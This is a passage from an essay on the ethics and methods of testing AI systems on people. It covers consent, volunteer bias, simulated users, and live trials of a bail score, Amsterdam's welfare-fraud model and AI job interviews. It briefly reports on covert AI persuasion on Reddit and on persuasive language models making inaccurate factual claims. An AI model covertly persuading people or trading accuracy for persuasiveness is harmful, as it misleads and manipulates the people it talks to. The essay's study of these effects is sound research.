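If the jail still wants to go ahead, only a live test will show what officers do with the flags. They might check each call carefully, punish callers on the strength of a flag alone, or start ignoring flags after the first fifty mistakes. The software could prevent a stabbing, put an innocent man in isolation, or make no difference, depending on which they do.

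### Paid volunteers

Ten plots are too few for a good estimate of how many the software catches. If it catches 8 of 10, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. The jail could pay volunteers outside prison to make 200 calls in which they plan an imaginary crime. If the software caught 160 of these, the plausible range would narrow to about 74% to 85%. But this would be its detection rate for people playing a part, which is also a weakness of iBorderCtrl's suitcase experiment.

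Officers could volunteer too, by reviewing staged calls and saying what they would do about each flag. This would show whether they understand that most flags are wrong. But they would know that their decisions couldn't harm a real prisoner, and they might take more care than they would at the end of a night shift.

Researchers can learn much more from volunteers when they study how an AI system affects the person talking to it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied AI persuasion, which the Zurich team investigated secretly on Reddit. They recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All gave informed consent, and three review bodies approved the work. Participants rated their agreement with political statements, talked to one of 19 language models instructed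 to persuade them, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

With so many participants, Hackenburg and colleagues could measure small effects. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which the Zurich team had tried by profiling strangers, added only 0.43 percentage points of persuasion on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. The most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate, with about 30% of the models' factual claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

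Studies with consent can also follow people over time and measure what they do. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original persuasive effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, whose participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, found that an initial AI effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. An AI fundraiser increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

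Measuring behaviour matters because a change of opinion may predict it poorly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers two studies of 17,950 consenting participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites this research as showing that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated.

These studies may miss how people behave when nobody has paid them to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants talked for nine minutes on average, although they could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid. But they think it is unclear whether people would keep up demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. Someone who would never sign up for such a study may also react differently, or close the chat as soon as it turns to politics.

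### Opt-in live tests

The jail could ask prisoners to let the software scan their calls and let officers act on the flags. People who are planning crimes would presumably refuse. A test on 1,000 calls from volunteers might not include a single plot, so it would reveal almost nothing about how many plots the software catches.

The test with volunteers would still produce about 20 false alarms if their calls resembled everyone else's. That is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate roughly and to see how officers treat people whom the software wrongly flags. The people on the other end of the line would also have to agree. Officers may be gentler with a flagged caller if they know everyone in the test volunteered.

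An opt-in live test is easier to run when the people it needs to study have no reason to avoid it. Users who volunteer to try an early version of a chatbot can show whether it confuses people or gives bad advice. They are probably keener on new technology than most users, so the company should be cautious about assuming that an elderly customer would manage as well as they do.

### Research platforms

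Researchers can also ask people to join a platform for research without telling them the details of a particular experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes such an experiment. In summer 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants earned $4 for each week of the main experiment in which they held at least ten conversations on the platform. In both the persuasion and comparison groups, 81% answered the final survey.

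A single conversation can shift opinions by ten points in survey experiments, but the small effect here suggests that people may change their answers just after an argument without changing their politics much. The study also shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion over weeks without planting bots among people who never enrolled. Its main weakness is that fewer than one in a thousand of the voters invited took part. Those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general, and engaged people may be harder to persuade.

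Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, propose a way to study consenting participants as they use a real social network. Some networks, such as Bluesky, let outsiders copy and modify parts of their software. Researchers could build their own version of the app, invite people to use it, and explain the study when they sign up. Participants would then read posts from real people, and the researchers could randomly change what the app shows them.

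In the proposal's main example, the researchers want to know whether warning labels stop people from sharing false claims. Some participants see the labels and others don't. If a participant shares a false claim, the app shows it as shared without actually sharing it, so the experiment doesn't spread misinformation to outsiders. The app also hides participants' new posts from outsiders. These precautions protect people who never agreed to take part, but make the experience less realistic. Someone whose posts suddenly get no replies from friends may stop posting. The researchers would also have to explain the deception afterwards.

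Condom-Tibau and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Few people may opt in, and participants can influence each other, which blurs the comparison between groups. Researchers can change only the open parts of a network, and they need the technical skill to keep their version running throughout the study. The proposal compares research methods from the experimenter's point of view and does not cover participants' welfare, so an ethics board would still have to consider whether a particular experiment might hurt them.

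The Zurich team could perhaps have used such an app to test AI-written replies on people who knew some replies might come from AI. A jail's phone system doesn't allow this, because outsiders can't modify it and prisoners can't switch to a different version.

### How volunteers differ from everyone else

Medical researchers have measured how asking for consent changes who ends up in a study. A large Swiss hospital wrote to 44,819 former patients asking to use their data, and 23% signed a consent form. *REPRESENT* compared them with the patients who did not respond. Those who signed had a median age of 54, against 44 for the non-responders, and tended to have more illnesses. Swiss citizens made up 64% of those who signed and 48% of the non-responders. If the hospital tested a diagnostic program only on patients who had signed, it would have too little data on younger people and foreigners.

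Asking for consent can also leave out the sickest people. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a randomised comparison of two ways to recruit patients for a study of angina, a type of chest pain. Researchers asked one group to opt in and expected the other to attend unless they opted out. In the opt-in group, 38% came to the clinic, compared with 50% in the opt-out group, whose members were in poorer health. Participants in UK Biobank, a volunteer health database, are also healthier and better off than the British population, according to *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026). The paper adds that volunteer samples may systematically miss people who are homeless, severely ill or living in institutions.

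The bias therefore runs in different directions in different studies. Researchers can still correct for part of it when they have some information about the people who did not agree, although *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures* concludes from this inconsistency that they cannot. The Swiss hospital knew its patients' ages and nationalities, so researchers could give more weight to the groups that rarely signed. They could not correct for differences the hospital had never recorded, such as distrust of doctors.

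An unrepresentative group also doesn't always give a wrong answer. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* uses the term "consent bias" only when the results are false or misleading, and cites some cases where consent produced such results and others where it didn't. Suppose that half of the jail's calls come from prisoners who would agree to a test, and that the software wrongly flags 1% of their innocent calls but 3% of everyone else's. A test on volunteers would then suggest about 100 false alarms in 10,000 calls, when the true figure is 200. But that test might still be good enough if the jail only wanted to know which of two programs raises fewer false alarms.

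The reason people are missing also matters. *Ethical issues in implementation research* reports two studies in which family doctors' patients in Britain and the United States agreed at similar rates to let researchers see their records. Of the British patients, 7% refused and 32% did not respond, while of the Americans, 25% refused and 8% did not respond. Reminders might have reduced the bias in the British study, but most of the missing Americans had refused.

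This evidence gives some support to claims like the one Meta's researchers made, without testing it, that consent would bias their results. But it comes from medical studies and doesn't show how large the bias would be for a particular AI system. Even proof of bias wouldn't settle the moral question. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* accepts for the sake of argument that requiring consent will sometimes lead to avoidable harm, and still defends the requirement.

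### Simulated users

If a language model could play the part of a shopper, voter or prisoner well enough, researchers would not need to recruit anyone. Models can already predict the results of many experiments. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) collected 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion they produced two false alternatives, one with the effect reversed and one with no effect. Given a description of the experiment, GPT-4o chose the correct conclusion from the three 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

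That is a good result, but the model had to predict only the direction of an effect, not its size. It also got 71% of the conclusions right nearly every time and 18% wrong nearly every time, so running it again would not expose its mistakes. Chen and colleagues think it has trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Their evidence is fairly weak, because topic and tone together explain less than 8% of the variation in accuracy.

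The size of an effect is harder to predict. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they systematically overestimated the effects' size.

Models can do much worse outside surveys. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. Without data from the trial itself, the models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. In the Swedish data used to check the predictions, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 points. Four models trained on related studies predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

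Training the models on a fifth of the real participants brought their predicted vaccination rates close to the true ones, but the models had mostly copied that sample, including its errors. By chance, the payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in the sample, and models trained on it alone predicted an increase of between 1.6 and 2.8 points. Across all the Swedish treatments, assuming that no treatment had any effect was about as accurate as using the models. Batistoni and colleagues conclude that a model can imitate what people did without learning how a treatment changes it, which is what a trial is supposed to find out.

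Companies are also interested in simulated A/B tests. In *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 simulated shoppers to Amazon's website, where half saw the usual list of search filters and half saw a shorter one. The shoppers who saw the shorter list made 414 purchases, compared with 403 for those who saw the usual list. Lu and colleagues call this difference statistically significant and say a parallel test on 2 million people showed a difference in the same direction. But the published counts give a chi-square of about 0.8, not the reported 5.51, so the difference is well within what chance would produce. The simulated shoppers also made 1.4 searches per session, compared with 6.4 for real customers.

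Lu and colleagues say their system should complement tests on real users, not replace them. They suggest using it to look for problems among people who are hard or ethically sensitive to recruit, such as older adults. This would be one of the best reasons to use simulated users, but the simulations may imitate some of these groups especially badly.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria ask an AI customer-service agent to do things such as return an order. They compared its success with real and simulated users at six levels of difficulty, using the formula

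calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|,

where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the agent's success rates with humans and simulated users at level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of human attempts at that level. The error was 11.7 percentage points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent itself succeeded 51% of the time with the first group and 39% with the second. A company that relied on simulated users would therefore have learned least about the American customers whom its agent served worst.

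The gap was widest among people over 55, at 52% against 33%, though only 22 of the older participants spoke African American Vernacular English. Simulated users were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on similar tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 and humans scored 92.7. Models rated the service too highly, with GPT-5.1 overestimating its overall quality by 18% of the scale.

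Giving a model detailed information about a real person helps less than one might expect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins" built from participants' answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 new studies, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only 0.20.

Newer models will probably imitate people better than GPT-4o did. The jail could already have a model write thousands of imaginary phone calls and hide a plot in some of them. This would be a cheap way to find obvious faults, such as software that flags every mention of a court date, but it would not reliably show how the software handles a dialect or private slang that the model imitates badly. To make the imaginary prisoners more realistic, the developer would need recordings of real ones, and would have to decide whether to ask their permission. It would then need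 more real calls to check whether the imitations were accurate.

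## Whether tests help the people they are run on

People who never agreed to a test may still benefit if its results change how an authority treats others like them. The safety exception depends on this, because in the break-even example a test was worthwhile only if it had some chance of stopping a flawed release. The reply to critics of testing on captive people, that a test can protect the group from a worse system, also depends on it. Some evidence comes from three live tests, in a bail court, a welfare office and a recruitment firm, where people had little or no power to decline.

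### A bail score in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score on people who had just been arrested and were still in jail. Each of them appeared before a court commissioner, who usually took three to seven minutes to decide how to release them. The commissioner could release them on a signature bond, which required no payment, or set cash bail, which they had to pay before leaving jail.

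The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, is a fixed formula based on a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It gives one rating from 1 to 6 for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and another for the risk that they will be arrested for a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the commissioner can ignore.

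From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners and lawyers received the score only if the case number was even. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, explain that they chose this method because everyone in court could see the number and notice a missing printout. One drawback was that someone arrested twice could be in both groups. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who held most of the hearings, also thought he got better at guessing scores he had not seen, which could have made the score look less useful than it was.

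A printout of the score could matter a great deal to a defendant. In a hearing that PBS Wisconsin reported, the prosecution asked for $300 in bail from a man accused of punching his fiancée. The commissioner thought it was "a close call", followed the score and released him on a signature bond. If his case number had been odd, the commissioner would not have had the score, and the man might have had to pay or stay in jail. His fiancée also had a stake in the decision, although she was not a test subject.

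Hanson liked the score and believed it improved his decisions. He told the researchers he would be "astonished" if it made no difference to crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

### Whether the score improved decisions

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, looked for two kinds of error in interim data on 1,891 cases. A commissioner could give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or set cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers cannot observe the second error directly, because they never learn what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it.

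Randomisation avoids this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and commissioners give signature bonds to 700 people in each. Without the score, 500 of those released stay out of trouble, and with it, 520 do. The groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, even though nobody knows that number. The score therefore spared about 20 of them needless bail and cut the number of failed releases from 200 to 180.

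In the real data, the score did not significantly change the error rate. Commissioners' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and 25% when they had. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors about missed court dates and violent crime, and in particular would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it.

The method assumes that the printout affects a defendant's later behaviour only by changing the commissioner's decision. But Greiner and colleagues report that officials usually mentioned the score aloud in court. A defendant who heard that he was likely to miss his next hearing might have taken more care to attend, though this effect was probably small.

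The final results came out in January 2024. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants rated 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58% when he did not. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with scores were linked to new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

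Danser and colleagues suspect that the score predicted risk poorly and that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If so, even a much more accurate score could not have prevented many crimes.

Their conclusion that the score did no harm is a fair summary of the averages. But some people with high ratings had to find a few hundred dollars for bail because their case number was even, and this made the public no safer. Others with low ratings avoided bail for the same reason. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of early data, also found tentative signs that the score made commissioners more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter with men rated as risky.

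The result does not seem unusual. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Why the researchers did not ask defendants

Officials told defendants about the study while they were in custody, according to a county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The memo does not mention any chance to decline.

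James Greiner, who led the research, defended randomisation by arguing that nobody knew whether the score helped. In Harvard Law School's *Overcoming obstacles to experiments in legal practice*, he says that when nobody knows which of two options is better and researchers assign someone to one at random, "we haven't done any harm to that person". Doctors use the same principle when they compare two treatments. Hanson's confidence in the score supports Greiner's argument, because Hanson was an experienced official and still proved to be wrong.

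But uncertainty about which option is better does not explain why nobody could refuse. The researchers would also have needed to argue that asking for consent was impracticable, and they had some grounds for this. They worried that any confusion in court could keep people in jail longer. Defendants with long criminal records would also have had reason to refuse, which would have left the trial with too few of the people most affected by the score. However, an assistant from the public defender's office already tried to interview new arrivals each morning and could perhaps have asked them.

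Greiner and Shannon Sewards, an expert on ethics boards, have since used one of his group's studies of pretrial scores as their example of when researchers might need consent, in Proof Over Precedent's *When is Informed Consent Unnecessary?* (2025).

Some campaigners object to randomising anything to do with bail. Katy Naples-Mitchell, a lawyer at a Harvard racial justice institute, told Law360 that jail before trial is already known to hurt people, so researchers should not deny release to a control group. That is a strong objection to a trial that withholds bail money, but the Dane County trial withheld only a printout of unknown value. Bret Bucklen, who runs trials in Pennsylvania's prisons, replied that nobody would need to evaluate a programme already known to work. He added that the prisoners in his studies always consent, so it is sometimes possible to randomise people in custody with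 their consent.

### What the county did with the result

On 3 January 2020, the county began providing the score in all eligible cases, seven months before the interim report of the test's results and four years before the final one. Someone arrested in 2021 was therefore subject to a score that the county had tested but did not yet know to be useful.

The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports that the score did not bring the hoped-for improvements, but still describes it as a tool that commissioners use. The trial had found no overall harm, so keeping the score was not reckless. It did cost money, since the county employed two full-time staff in 2020 to produce the scores. Dane County (2026) announced in February that it would receive 12 months of outside help to review its pretrial system. The trial's results may still influence what the county does.

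### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, software meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. It calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, excluding gender and ethnic background, and referred any application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. The investigator could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias.

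The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

These comparisons depend on how the city measured fairness. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But among those it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch did not need investigating, so a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city compared shares of all applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

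The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which a Western applicant had needed investigation or a non-Western applicant had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This almost eliminated the gap between the two groups. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, but the city went ahead with it.

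From June to August 2023, the model checked every new application, and a flag now led to a real investigation. The City of Amsterdam described the pilot in the Dutch government's algorithm register and said it would decide afterwards whether the new method was better for residents. Anyone who found the entry could learn about the test, but could avoid it only by not applying for welfare.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city also carried out more investigations than before, but an investigation was hardly any more likely to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the cases used to train the model had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on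 welfare. It is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

In late November 2023 the city announced that it was dropping the system. This protected future applicants from its mistakes, but the people it had wrongly flagged that summer had already been investigated needlessly. The city could probably have avoided many of these investigations by first running the retrained model on new applications without consequences for the applicants, as it had done with the original. It could also have kept caseworkers' screening for a random half of applications. Because the model completely replaced that screening, the city could not compare the two methods directly during the pilot.

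Dropping Smart Check did not make the process fair either. Applicants went back to being screened by caseworkers, who had been more likely to wrongly investigate women than men.

### Job interviews led by AI

The people in the third test had more freedom, but they needed work. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The AI spoke to applicants by phone and followed the same guide as the human interviewers. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whether to offer a job.

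The AI raised the share of applicants who received an offer from 8.70% to 9.73%, a 12% increase. It also raised the share who started work by 18% and the share who were still employed a month later by 17%. Of the firm's recruiters, 48% had predicted lower retention and only 13% had predicted higher.

The applicants assigned to human interviewers lost out. About 140 more of them would have received offers at the AI group's rate. But nobody knew this beforehand, and the firm could have assigned everyone to either kind of interview. Recruiters judged applicants against a standard, not directly against each other, so an extra offer to one person did not have to take a job from someone else. However, the firm had general hiring targets, which may have limited the total.

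At the start of the call, the AI said that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. This was more than many test subjects learn, but it was not the same as asking them to join a study. Jabarian and Henkel call their study a "natural field experiment", the term economists use for an experiment whose participants do not know they are in it. The University of Chicago's ethics committee approved the research.

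When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. This figure may overstate their preference for it, because anyone who didn't choose in time got a call from the AI, which described the process and then asked them to decide. Some may have stayed with the AI because they were already talking to it. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average.

Among applicants interviewed by the AI, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to it, and 7% of its interviews had technical problems. The firm made offers only to applicants who completed an interview, so anyone who hung up could lose the chance of a job. In a survey, applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally, and fewer reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3%, compared with 6.0% with human interviewers). But only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and people who gave up on the interview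 may have been less likely to respond.

A later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, reports that the extra hires did not reduce productivity. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the productivity finding is narrower than those on offers and retention.

Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* that the firm now uses randomised trials when it introduces its own AI. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, and the firm had no say in the analysis or the decision to publish, which makes it less likely that this relationship affected the results.

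### When a bad result stops a system

| | Dane County | Amsterdam | Job interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained | Some defendants with low ratings | Later applicants | Applicants interviewed by AI, and the firm |
| Who bore the risk | Defendants, and possible victims of crime | Applicants wrongly investigated | Applicants who got the worse interviewer |
| Were results published? | Yes | Yes, partly after a records request | Yes |
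| What happened next | The county kept the score | The city dropped the system | The firm kept testing AI |

Two of the three systems had disappointing results, but only Amsterdam dropped its system, probably in part because its results were worse. Smart Check led to more investigations when the city wanted fewer, while the bail score made no measurable difference.

The timing probably mattered too. Amsterdam ran a three-month pilot and then decided whether to go on. Dane County had already extended the score to everyone by the time it learned that the score did not help, so officials would have had to take away a tool that commissioners were used to. An ethics board that approves a live test for the sake of later subjects could require the authority to switch the system off when the test ends and keep it off until the results are in. The authority would then need a reason to start using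 the system again, instead of a reason to stop. In Dane County this would have meant four years without the score. A county with a more useful tool might reasonably resent such a wait, so a board could allow earlier use if interim results were clearly good.

The job-interview experiment had a good result, so it cannot show whether a bad one would have stopped the firm from using the AI. The firm had already assigned three times as many applicants to the AI as to human interviewers, which suggests it was somewhat committed to the AI.

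Critics can act on the results of even an imperfect test. Rotterdam also scored people on welfare, but told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code for checking whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias, so officials there had no such results that could have persuaded them to stop.

### Tests that stay secret

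Three published tests are too few to show how often bad results lead an authority to drop a system. If one of two authorities with bad results drops its system, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Amsterdam gave journalists its code and ran their analyses on data it could not legally share. Dane County invited Harvard researchers into its courtroom. Organisations this open may be more willing than others to act on bad news, so these cases may make testing look more useful to its subjects than it usually is. They could also understate its usefulness. A company that finds in a hidden test that its chatbot upsets people may quietly abandon the new version, and nobody outside the company would count that as a success.

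Secret tests also keep outsiders from learning how the subjects were affected. Lighthouse Reports could work out which groups Smart Check wrongly flagged because the city kept records of each group and shared the totals. When Securus piloted its call-monitoring model at undisclosed sites, outsiders could not find out how many callers it wrongly flagged or whether the company changed anything as a result.

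Public registration would help fill this gap. If organisations had to list every live test before it began, as Jabarian and Henkel did with their experiment, outsiders could see which tests never produced a published result and ask why. The EU has a database of real-world tests, but by default only the authorities can see the entries.
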